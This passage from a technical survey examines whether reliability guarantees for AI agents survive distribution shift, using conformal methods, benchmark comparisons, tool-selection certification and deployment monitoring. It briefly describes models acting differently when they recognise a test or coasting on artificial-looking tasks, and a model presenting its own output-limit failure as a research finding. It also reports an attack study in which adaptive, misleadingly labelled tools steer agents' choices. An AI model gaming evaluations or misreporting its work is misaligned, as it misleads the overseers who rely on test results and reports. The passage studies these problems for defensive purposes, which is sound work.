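to the deployment failure rate. Neither bound limits this term. The mix may be exactly the same, with D = 0 and W = 1, while the failure rate goes from 0 to 100%.

Agents that modify themselves raise this problem after every update. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such an agent typically changes its harness in response to failed tasks, and the change may make it worse at tasks it used to complete. Let Z be the old agent's failure rate, L the part of the overall gain that comes from previously failed tasks, and δ the largest average change allowed on previously successful ones. Cai and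 colleagues prove that

overall gain ≥ L − (1−Z)δ

With Z = 20%, L = 6 percentage points and δ = 5 points, the new agent's average score is at least 2 points higher. The operator has to estimate these quantities on a validation set of user tasks and allow for sampling error. When the user tasks change over a series of updates, the researchers subtract the accumulated total variation distance from the guaranteed gain.

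However, a retry loop can leave more tasks unfinished even when the agent's average success probability per attempt rises. Suppose the old agent has a 50% chance on every task, so ten attempts leave 0.1% of tasks unfinished. The new version has a 90% chance on four fifths of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is higher, at 72%, but ten attempts leave 20% of tasks unfinished. The theorem would rule out this update if the operator applied it to the whole loop and scored completion within ten attempts.

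A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its success probability in deployment can differ from the one in the evaluation even if the model, harness and tasks are the same. If an agent completes 95% of tasks when it recognises a test and 80% otherwise, and it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured success rate is 89%. Its failure rate in deployment is then 20% instead of 11%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 89% estimate more precise. The success probability can also be higher in deployment, for example if a model puts less effort into tasks that look artificial.

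### How benchmark tasks differ from real work

Benchmarks are rarely random samples of anyone's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two reasons why scores can overstate how well a model performs in practice: benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks.

Training on benchmark tasks makes the evaluation mix differ from the deployment mix, because only the evaluation then contains tasks the model has seen. Suppose that 100 of the 200 tasks in the earlier example were in the training data and the agent completed all of them. All 24 failures are then among the other 100 tasks, so the estimated failure rate for unseen tasks is 24% instead of 12%, and the 95% upper bound is about 32% instead of 16.5%. The density-ratio bound gives nearly the same answer, since unseen tasks are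 twice as common in deployment as in the evaluation. But the operator can use this bound only if the developer discloses how much of the benchmark the model has seen.

The preference for easily graded tasks probably has a larger effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. Programs can check much of this work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave the same model and five others 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect from colleagues.

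The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result from either model if an employee had submitted it. By that standard, neither model completed any task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. A checker that only looked for a finished report would have accepted this one.

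The way tasks are selected can also make a test harder than the work an agent does in deployment. Epoch dropped a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Test designers often remove solved tasks because they no longer distinguish between models, but a deployed agent would still receive them.

Epoch repeated the comparison in November 2026 with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

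A single employer supplied and hand-picked the tasks in both rounds. The results are therefore good evidence that a leading benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work at a particular workplace, but weak evidence of how the same models would do elsewhere.

Even the ranking of models depends on the task mix. Lee compares the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology, although they considered it bad at software engineering. An overall score depends on how much weight each field gets, and an operator's own tasks weight the fields differently.

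The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. At the benchmark's release, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results no longer reflect the best available models. The newer runs used stronger harnesses, so the increase does not come from the models alone. Still, a completion guarantee based on a coding benchmark would have been false for these projects.

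### When someone adds new tools

An agent's tools can change even if its operator does nothing. Many agents choose from open registries, where anyone can publish a tool with a name and a description. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures how much added tools can worsen an agent's choice of tool. Its method, LLMCert-T, tests agents that choose in two stages. A search program narrows a pool of about 300 tools to the ten that best match a request, and a language model then selects one.

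Four small open models chose a suitable tool from the original pool 71% to 77% of the time. The researchers then added five tools per round, written by another language model. In the "distractor" test, these tools did not do what the user wanted but had labels such as "[official]" or "v2". After each round, the writing model received the agent's choice and wrote five replacements. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in every round. The researchers computed a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the success rate from 1,000 trials to show that the rate was low.

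| Rounds of added tools | 95% upper bound, distractors | 95% upper bound, near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The paper's headline result of 0.20 is too pessimistic for a retry loop, which needs one successful attempt rather than ten in a row. The fair comparison is the one-round bound of 0.50, which is still far below the success rate on the original pool. A lower bound computed on that pool would therefore be false after a single round of additions.

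Near-duplicates of the right tool also pushed it off the list of ten that the model could see, in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. Retrying cannot help while the right tool is missing from the list. When the researchers forced a suitable tool onto the list in the distractor test, the ten-round bound rose only to 0.43, so the models often chose badly even when a good option was available. None of five defences raised the distractor bound above 0.30.

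These tests are closer to an attack than to the ordinary growth of a registry, because the added tools adapt to the agent's choices. Even without this feedback, ten rounds of distractors lowered the bound from 0.81 to 0.37, and feedback lowered it further to 0.20. This suggests that the distractors alone caused most of the drop, although Yeon and colleagues attribute most of it to feedback. The guarantee may therefore fail even when nobody is targeting the agent.

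Whether a new tool counts as a changed mix or a changed agent depends partly on how "task" is defined. New tools change the agent's success on a task if "task" means only the user's request, but they change the mix if it means the request together with the available tools. The earlier bounds apply under the second definition, but they are not useful. A tool pool with new tools had no chance of appearing in the evaluation, so W is infinite, and if every deployment task uses such a pool, D is 1.

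### Bounds that survived a shift and bounds that broke

Some guarantees have held outside the conditions their proofs cover. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested one on simulated robot arms that pick up and move objects. A model proposes several movements and a scoring program selects the best. BOKBO then estimates whether that movement would use excessive force, and the robot does nothing if the estimate is above a threshold. BOKBO sets the threshold with conformal risk control, which uses labelled past decisions to keep an average error rate below a target. The target was for at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe. This guarantee bounds harm rather than completion, but it also assumes that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution.

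They repeated the calibration on many random splits of the data and then changed the conditions:

| Change after calibration | Median share of executed movements that were unsafe | Splits that met the 5% target | Movements executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
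| More random noise in the proposed movements | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

In the middle three rows, the typical unsafe rate stayed below 5%, though about a fifth of the splits exceeded 5%. In all three, the robot also executed fewer movements, so the safety estimate had responded to the unfamiliar conditions. With more noise, the robot executed more movements than before even though they were more dangerous, so the system's behaviour would have given the operator no warning.

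Two further tests also went badly. Singh and colleagues trained the estimator on seven tasks and applied it to three others. The median unsafe rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%, all above the target, though the researchers count the first two as successes. When they applied an estimator trained on one robot model to the movements of another, only 42% of splits met the target. Training and calibrating on the second model's data raised the share to 84%, which fits the earlier point that a changed agent needs a new evaluation.

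Even without a shift, the calibration rule guarantees less than the theorem claims. The rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. The theorem concerns the unsafe share of executed movements only, which is larger because the robot sometimes does nothing. If the robot executes 78% of movements, a 5% limit on all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed movements (0.05/0.78) to be unsafe. The printed proof does not account for this difference.

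*PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a bound that still held when harder problems were added to the test set. A faster model answers each question first, and the system passes the question to a slower "thinking" model if the first answer seems too uncertain. The researchers chose the uncertainty threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the system would lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with always using the thinking model. They calibrated the threshold on 300 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested it on groups of 200 that included 20, 40 or 60 problems from AIME, a harder contest.

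With an uncertainty score based on the model's output probabilities, the average losses were 1.9%, 2.2% and 2.1%, all within the tolerance. As the AIME share grew, the system sent more problems to the thinking model, from 27% to 37%. In a separate test on AIME problems alone, it sent 98% of them and had no loss, but it used a third more tokens than the thinking model alone would have. The bound held because harder problems also received higher uncertainty scores. A shift to problems that the non-thinking model answers confidently but wrongly would have broken the bound, as the extra noise did for BOKBO.

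The loss in this experiment also differs from a failure rate, because it counts a problem against the system only if the cheap model gets it wrong and the thinking model gets it right. If both fail, the loss is zero. A system that sent every task to a thinking model that could solve none of them would satisfy the bound and complete nothing. The guarantee that held on the AIME problems limits only how often the system does worse than the thinking model, whose own success rate may have fallen.

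### What "distribution-free" certificates still assume

Papers on reliability often describe their guarantees as distribution-free, meaning that they hold for any distribution of tasks, provided that the evaluation and deployment tasks share it. Such guarantees don't protect against distribution shift. For example, the Clopper–Pearson bound on 200 random tasks holds for any task mixture, but it can fail if the mixture changes between evaluation and deployment.

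*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) offers a certificate of this kind for a given AI system and task. The system answers each question several times (for example, ten), and its most frequent answer is its final answer. A person checks the final answers to n randomly chosen questions, typically 50 to 100. The "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by n+1. GPT-4.1 has a level of 94.6% on school-level word problems, while its smallest variant has 66.5% on a broad test of knowledge.

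The guarantee needs the checked questions and the future one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Mouzouni describes the guarantee as needing no assumptions about the data distribution, but it does need this condition. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, while benchmark questions followed by customer questions generally aren't.

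The reliability level is also not a confidence bound, even when nothing shifts. It is slightly too low on average over repeated checks, but a single batch can easily give a level that is too high. If 48 of 50 answers are correct, the reliability level is 48/51, or 94.1%, while the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 87.9%. If the true rate were 94%, a batch of 50 would give a level above it about 42% of the time. An operator who needs a bound that is true in 95% of evaluations should use the Clopper–Pearson bound.

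Some methods, including the main procedure in *PAC Reasoning*, weaken the claim further by using a normal approximation. In the paper's simulation with rare losses and 500 calibration results, the procedure exceeded its tolerance in 11.7% of runs instead of the intended 5%, while an exact binomial bound exceeded it in 4.3%. The paper also states that its guarantee does not cover distribution shift and that operators may have to recalibrate whenever the models, the uncertainty score or the deployment tasks change.

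LLMCert-T makes its assumption more visible because each certificate specifies the process that generates the added tools. The certificate applies only to that process, and Yeon and colleagues note that a stronger generator could lower the success rate. An operator can at least compare the description of the process with the tools that appear in the registry.

Deployment tasks can break exchangeability just by coming after the evaluation, because users choose them partly based on how the agent has done so far. A team whose agent reliably finishes small bug fixes will probably start giving it larger ones, which the evaluator had no reason to test.

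## What can still be guaranteed after a shift

If only the mix of tasks is likely to change, the simplest protection is to evaluate each type of task separately.

### A separate bound for each type of task

Suppose an evaluator runs the whole retry loop on random bug fixes and random new features. The loop finishes all 183 bug fixes but leaves 20 of 100 features unfinished. At 97.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds on the failure rates are 0.02 and 0.292, which we can round up to 0.30. By the union bound, both are true with probability at least 95%. If bug fixes make up a share b of deployment tasks, the overall failure rate is at most

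0.02b + 0.30(1−b)

| Deployment mix (bug fixes/features) | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.076 |
| 50/50 | 0.16 |
| Any mix of the two | 0.30 |

Both bounds hold at once, so the operator can enter a new mix every week without further testing or loss of confidence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the same kind of reweighting for benchmark scores, which often give every domain equal weight.

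The operator has to know the mix. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one company used a model to sort its internal language-model requests into types. The model's labels matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the type. No type's share changed by more than three percentage points between two periods. In the example, a three-point rise in the share of features would raise the bound from 7.6% to 8.4%.

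Sorting errors can do more harm after the task mix shifts, even if the classifier's error rate stays the same. Suppose the classifier labels one feature in ten as a bug fix and makes no other mistakes. Features make up 2.4% of the tasks it labels as bug fixes when the mix is 80% bug fixes and 20% features, but 9.1% when the mix is 50/50. The bound for bug fixes may then be too low for the new mix.

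For a task type that the evaluation missed, the only safe bound is 1. If such tasks make up 5% of deployment and the rest keep the 80/20 mix, the overall bound rises from 7.6% to 12.2%. There is also no longer a useful bound that holds for every possible mix.

Changes in the failure rate within a task type are harder to notice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the interfaces of external tools change over time and that agents alter their own environment. If such a change raised the failure rate on bug fixes to 10%, the overall rate under a 50/50 mix could reach 20% instead of the guaranteed 16%, and monitoring the shares of the two types would not reveal the increase.

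Narrower types leave less room for hidden changes, but they require more testing. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples a system needs to show, with 95% confidence overall, that its error rate is at most 10% in every group. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups need 450 examples each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

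### Weighting individual tasks

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual tasks. It gives each evaluation task t a weight equal to its density ratio, w(t) = d(t)/e(t). The evaluator sums the weights of the unfinished tasks and divides by N, the number of tasks tested. On average, the result equals the deployment failure rate.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of tasks may change but the agent's chance of success on each task does not. It also requires that every deployment task could have appeared in the evaluation.

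Uneven weights waste data, because a few heavily weighted tasks largely determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². For an evaluation with 160 bug fixes and 40 features, it gives:

| Deployment mix (bug fixes/features) | Weight of a bug fix | Weight of a feature | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 50/50 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 128 |
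| 20/80 | 0.25 | 4 | 62 |

Rejection sampling, which Priye and colleagues use, gives a valid bound, but putting these sizes into the Clopper–Pearson formula does not. The evaluator keeps each task with probability w(t)/W, where W is the largest weight, so the kept tasks are a random sample from the deployment mix. For the 20/80 mix, this keeps all 40 features and about 10 of the 160 bug fixes. If the loop finished all 50, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%, compared with 1.5% if it finished all 200 tasks without a shift.

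Weights can also help set an attempt budget through conformal prediction, which ranks the evaluation results and finds a threshold that a new result will stay within with a chosen probability. Each result is the number of attempts a task took, or infinity if the agent never finished it. For a 90% chance of completion, the budget is the smallest k for which at least 90% of N+1 tasks finished within k attempts. The extra task is the new one, which the method treats as unfinished to be safe.

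Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to weighted data. For a new task x, the budget is the smallest k that satisfies

(total weight of tasks finished within k attempts) ≥ 0.9 × (Σ w(t) + w(x))

Suppose that all 160 bug fixes finished within two attempts. Of the 40 features, 24 finished within two attempts, ten took six attempts and six never finished. Without weights, a budget of two attempts is enough, because 184 tasks finished within it and 90% of 201 is about 181. For a new feature under a 50/50 mix, the rule requires a total weight of 182.25. The tasks that finished within two attempts have a total weight of only 160, and those that finished within six have 185, so the budget rises to six attempts. Under a 20/80 mix, the rule requires 183.6, but the total weight of all finished tasks is only 176, so no budget is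 enough.

The 90% is an average over repeated evaluations and new tasks, so it covers both kinds of risk, α and ε. But the budget from any one evaluation may still be too small.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. After a simulated shift, intervals designed to contain 90% of new measurements contained only 82.2%. Weighting raised this to 90.8% when the researchers knew the true weights and to 91.0% when they estimated them. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish the original data from the new data, then gave each point a weight proportional to p/(1−p), where p is the classifier's probability that the point came from the new data. One type of classifier sometimes gave p = 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities.

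Those data had only five input variables, and text is much harder. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider estimating density ratios from raw prompts infeasible, so they first convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Because w(x) can be so large that the method has to allow every possible answer, they also replace it with the largest weight in the calibration data.

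One study calibrated on one subject of a multiple-choice test and then tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several of the 16 models, the unweighted method missed its 90% target on more than half the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model. However, the proof allows coverage to fall below the target by an amount that depends on how the model's scores differ between subjects, and an operator can't measure that difference without graded deployment tasks. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses the same data more efficiently when the weights are known, but its guarantee no longer holds exactly for finite samples.

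### Worst-case bounds within a chosen distance

An operator who can't estimate weights can instead bound the failure rate for every deployment distribution within a distance ρ of the evaluation distribution. With total variation distance, the bound is R_e + ρ, which is the earlier bound with D replaced by ρ.

The amount added can be smaller if similar tasks have similar results. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the data points of one distribution must move to produce the other. If this distance is at most ρ, and moving a point by one unit changes its loss by at most L, the average loss can rise by at most Lρ.

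Their bound covers control programs that a designer draws at random from a distribution Q, after fitting Q to n training runs:

worst-case cost ≤ average training cost + Lρ + √( 2σ² (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n−1) )

L and σ² are averages over Q, and σ² measures how much the cost varies between runs. The designer fixed P, a distribution over programs, before seeing the data, and the relative entropy KL(Q‖P) penalises choosing a Q far from P. The bound is false with probability at most δ. More training runs reduce the last term but not Lρ, just as more attempts could not reduce the total variation distance.

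Herceg and Antunes tested the bound on a simulated moving object subject to random disturbances, with ρ = 0.08. After a shift, the ordinary bound was too low for every amount of training data they tried, while the robust bound held. But they chose a shift that stayed within ρ, so the test does not show how to choose ρ for a real deployment. Their ρ was also large. Each disturbance was a list of 22 random numbers with a typical length of about 0.094, so ρ allowed the average disturbance to move by almost the length of a typical one.

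This bound is difficult to apply to language-model agents. Changing one word in a request can turn an almost certain success into an almost certain failure, which would make L too large for the bound to be useful.

The operator has to choose ρ, and the guarantee can fail if the real shift is larger. Cai and colleagues base the choice on samples of tasks from evaluation and deployment. With m types of task and n tasks from each source, they would set

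ρ = (distance between the observed shares) + √(m/n) + √(2 ln(2/β)/n) + ζ

The two square roots allow for sampling error, which exceeds them with probability at most β. With 1,000 tasks from each source and β = 0.05, they add 13 percentage points for two task types and 23 for twenty. The last term, ζ, is the largest possible difference in success rate between two tasks of the same type. If a type includes some tasks the agent always finishes and others it never does, ζ is 1 and the bound is useless. An operator who sets ζ lower relies on judgement about how much the tasks within a type might change.

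Earlier shifts can provide better evidence. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns changes that a model cannot detect from the text. An operator who has graded results from after a shift can use the paper's bound to infer how strong the hidden change was. The strongest change inferred so far is a reasonable starting point for a worst-case bound, although the next one may be stronger.

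### Handing over the tasks an agent may not finish

Another option is to let the agent attempt only the tasks it is likely to finish and give the rest to people. Let h be the share of tasks handed over, ε_A an upper bound on the agent's failure rate on the tasks it accepts, and ε_H an upper bound on people's failure rate on the others. Then

share of all tasks the agent completes ≥ (1−h)(1−ε_A)

overall failure rate ≤ (1−h)ε_A + hε_H

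If the agent in the earlier example accepts only bug fixes, its guaranteed completion rate on accepted tasks is 98%. The table assumes that people fail to finish at most 5% of the features:

| Mix (bug fixes/features) | Agent attempts everything | Agent's share when it hands over features | Agent and people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | at least 92.4% | at least 78.4% | at least 97.4% |
| 50/50 | at least 84% | at least 49% | at least 96.5% |
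| 20/80 | at least 75.6% | at least 19.6% | at least 95.6% |

A claim of 98% reliability would be true in every row, even though the agent's guaranteed share of the work falls from 78.4% to 19.6%. A completion claim should therefore also state the hand-over rate, which the operator can measure without grading anything.

Besides sorting by type, a system can use a model's scores to decide what to hand over. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores possible next actions. The robot acts only if exactly one action scores above a threshold, and otherwise asks for help. The designers use conformal prediction to set the threshold so that the actions above it include the correct one with a chosen probability. That probability is reliable only if new instructions resemble those used for calibration.

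A strict target can block most of an agent's tool calls. Priye and colleagues studied an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B that chose the right tool call 83% of the time. With a target of 80% correct among accepted calls, their procedure accepted 79% of all calls. Raising the target to 90% reduced this to 17%.

Selecting which tasks an agent should not answer can also work worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that makes this selection. In one test, the monitor held back 186 tasks. The agent would have got 100 of these wrong, compared with about 130 in a random selection. The monitor is fast and makes no model calls, but it can filter out only errors in running tools.

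In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small coding model hands a task over to a larger one partway through if the small model seems unlikely to succeed. At the same cost, this worked better than checking finished answers. The paper's guarantee is relative to an ideal hand-over rule, so it does not bound the share of tasks the two models complete.

A shift can also make the hand-over rule wrong. Priye and colleagues tested this on programs that sort user requests by intent. When requests outside the known categories rose to 30%, only 75.3% of accepted answers were correct. Rejection sampling with the true mix raised this to 93.5%, but the programs then accepted only 45.5% of requests. With an estimated mix, they accepted 68.7% and were right on 86.7% of those.

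Reweighting did not help when the researchers kept the requests the same and turned some confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on newly graded requests restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the programs accepted only about half the requests. At a severity of 10%, they could not accept any requests.

A stronger guarantee is possible if the checker never accepts wrong work, failed attempts do no damage, and people take over every task still unfinished after k attempts. Everything the loop returns is then correct, so the overall failure rate is at most hε_H, whatever the task mix and however much the agent has changed. The bound ε_H must hold for the tasks the agent failed, which are probably harder than average.

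A shift can still increase the number of tasks that people have to finish, and the guarantee fails if they can't keep up. If the agent in the example attempts everything, it leaves people at most 7.6% of the tasks under the 80/20 mix, but up to 30% under another mix of the same two types.

### Grading deployment tasks

The remaining option is to measure the failure rate in deployment and withdraw the guarantee if it rises too far. The operator has to grade a random sample of tasks, because grading only those that users complain about would bias the measured rate.

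Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper bound on the failure rate from evaluation data and a lower bound from deployment data. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it after every task. The method ignores harmless changes. Of several distortions tested on a program that reads handwritten digits, only moving the digits out of position consistently did enough damage to cause an alarm, though it hardly affects a human reader.

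The number of graded tasks needed to detect a rise in the failure rate depends on the size of the rise. Suppose the guaranteed failure rate is at most 2% and the true rate rises to 5%. The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 after each failure and by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969 after each success, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. While the failure rate is at most 2%, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. This method is a form of confidence sequence whose lower bound passes 2% when the score reaches 20.

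At a failure rate of 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.05 ln 2.5 + 0.95 ln 0.969 = 0.0163

per graded task. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 184 graded tasks. The last failure usually carries the score past 20, so the exact average is somewhere between 184 and 241. The Hoeffding confidence sequence used earlier for a single task would need about 12,800.

If the operator grades one task in twenty, about 3,700 tasks go through the loop before 184 are graded. About 184 of the 3,700 fail, or 110 more than a 2% failure rate would allow.

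These figures assume that monitoring starts when the failure rate rises. If it starts 1,000 graded tasks earlier, the score will typically have fallen so low that it takes about 750 tasks at the 5% rate just to return to 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution, which is to start a new test at every task and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. False alarms will then occur eventually. A threshold of 10,000 keeps them at least 10,000 graded tasks apart on average, but detection takes longer:

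| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Graded tasks, threshold 20, test starts at the change | Graded tasks, threshold 10,000, new test at every task |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,350 | about 4,160 |
| 5% | about 184 | about 566 |
| 10% | about 36 | about 109 |

Each row uses a score designed for that rise. An operator who doesn't know which rise to expect can average the three scores. At a threshold of 20, this delays detection of a rise to 5% by at most about 67 graded tasks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the average delay is longer for smaller rises. When Priye and colleagues turned 2.5% of confident correct answers into errors, their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The monitor used a simple correction for repeated checks, which Podkopaev and Ramdas found much less sensitive than a confidence sequence.

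Grading by hand is expensive, so an operator may want to use a language model as the judge, but the judge's accuracy may also depend on the tasks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies a judge for one combination of model, settings and prompts. A change to any of these requires a new labelled sample, so the shift the operator wants to detect can invalidate the judge's certificate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests other signals to monitor, including how often people correct the output. Such a signal can give early warning, but the operator can infer the failure rate from it only if they know how the two are related.

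Other monitors are designed to flag individual runs before they fail. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which scores an agent's work after each step and limits the chance of ever flagging a successful run. The guarantee is weaker when E-valuator has to estimate how scores differ between successful and failed runs. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains the monitor itself to keep false alarms low and detect more failures. But limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures, because a monitor that never flags anything raises no false alarms.

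*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) combines monitoring with abstention. The system updates its evidence after each case and acts only when the model's score is above a threshold that the results so far support. Under their assumptions, the error rate among the cases it acts on stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of such cases. The margin does not depend on evaluation and deployment having the same distribution, but the system needs feedback on whether its actions were correct. The margin is ten times as large with 100 cases as with 10,000, so the bound is weakest just after deployment.
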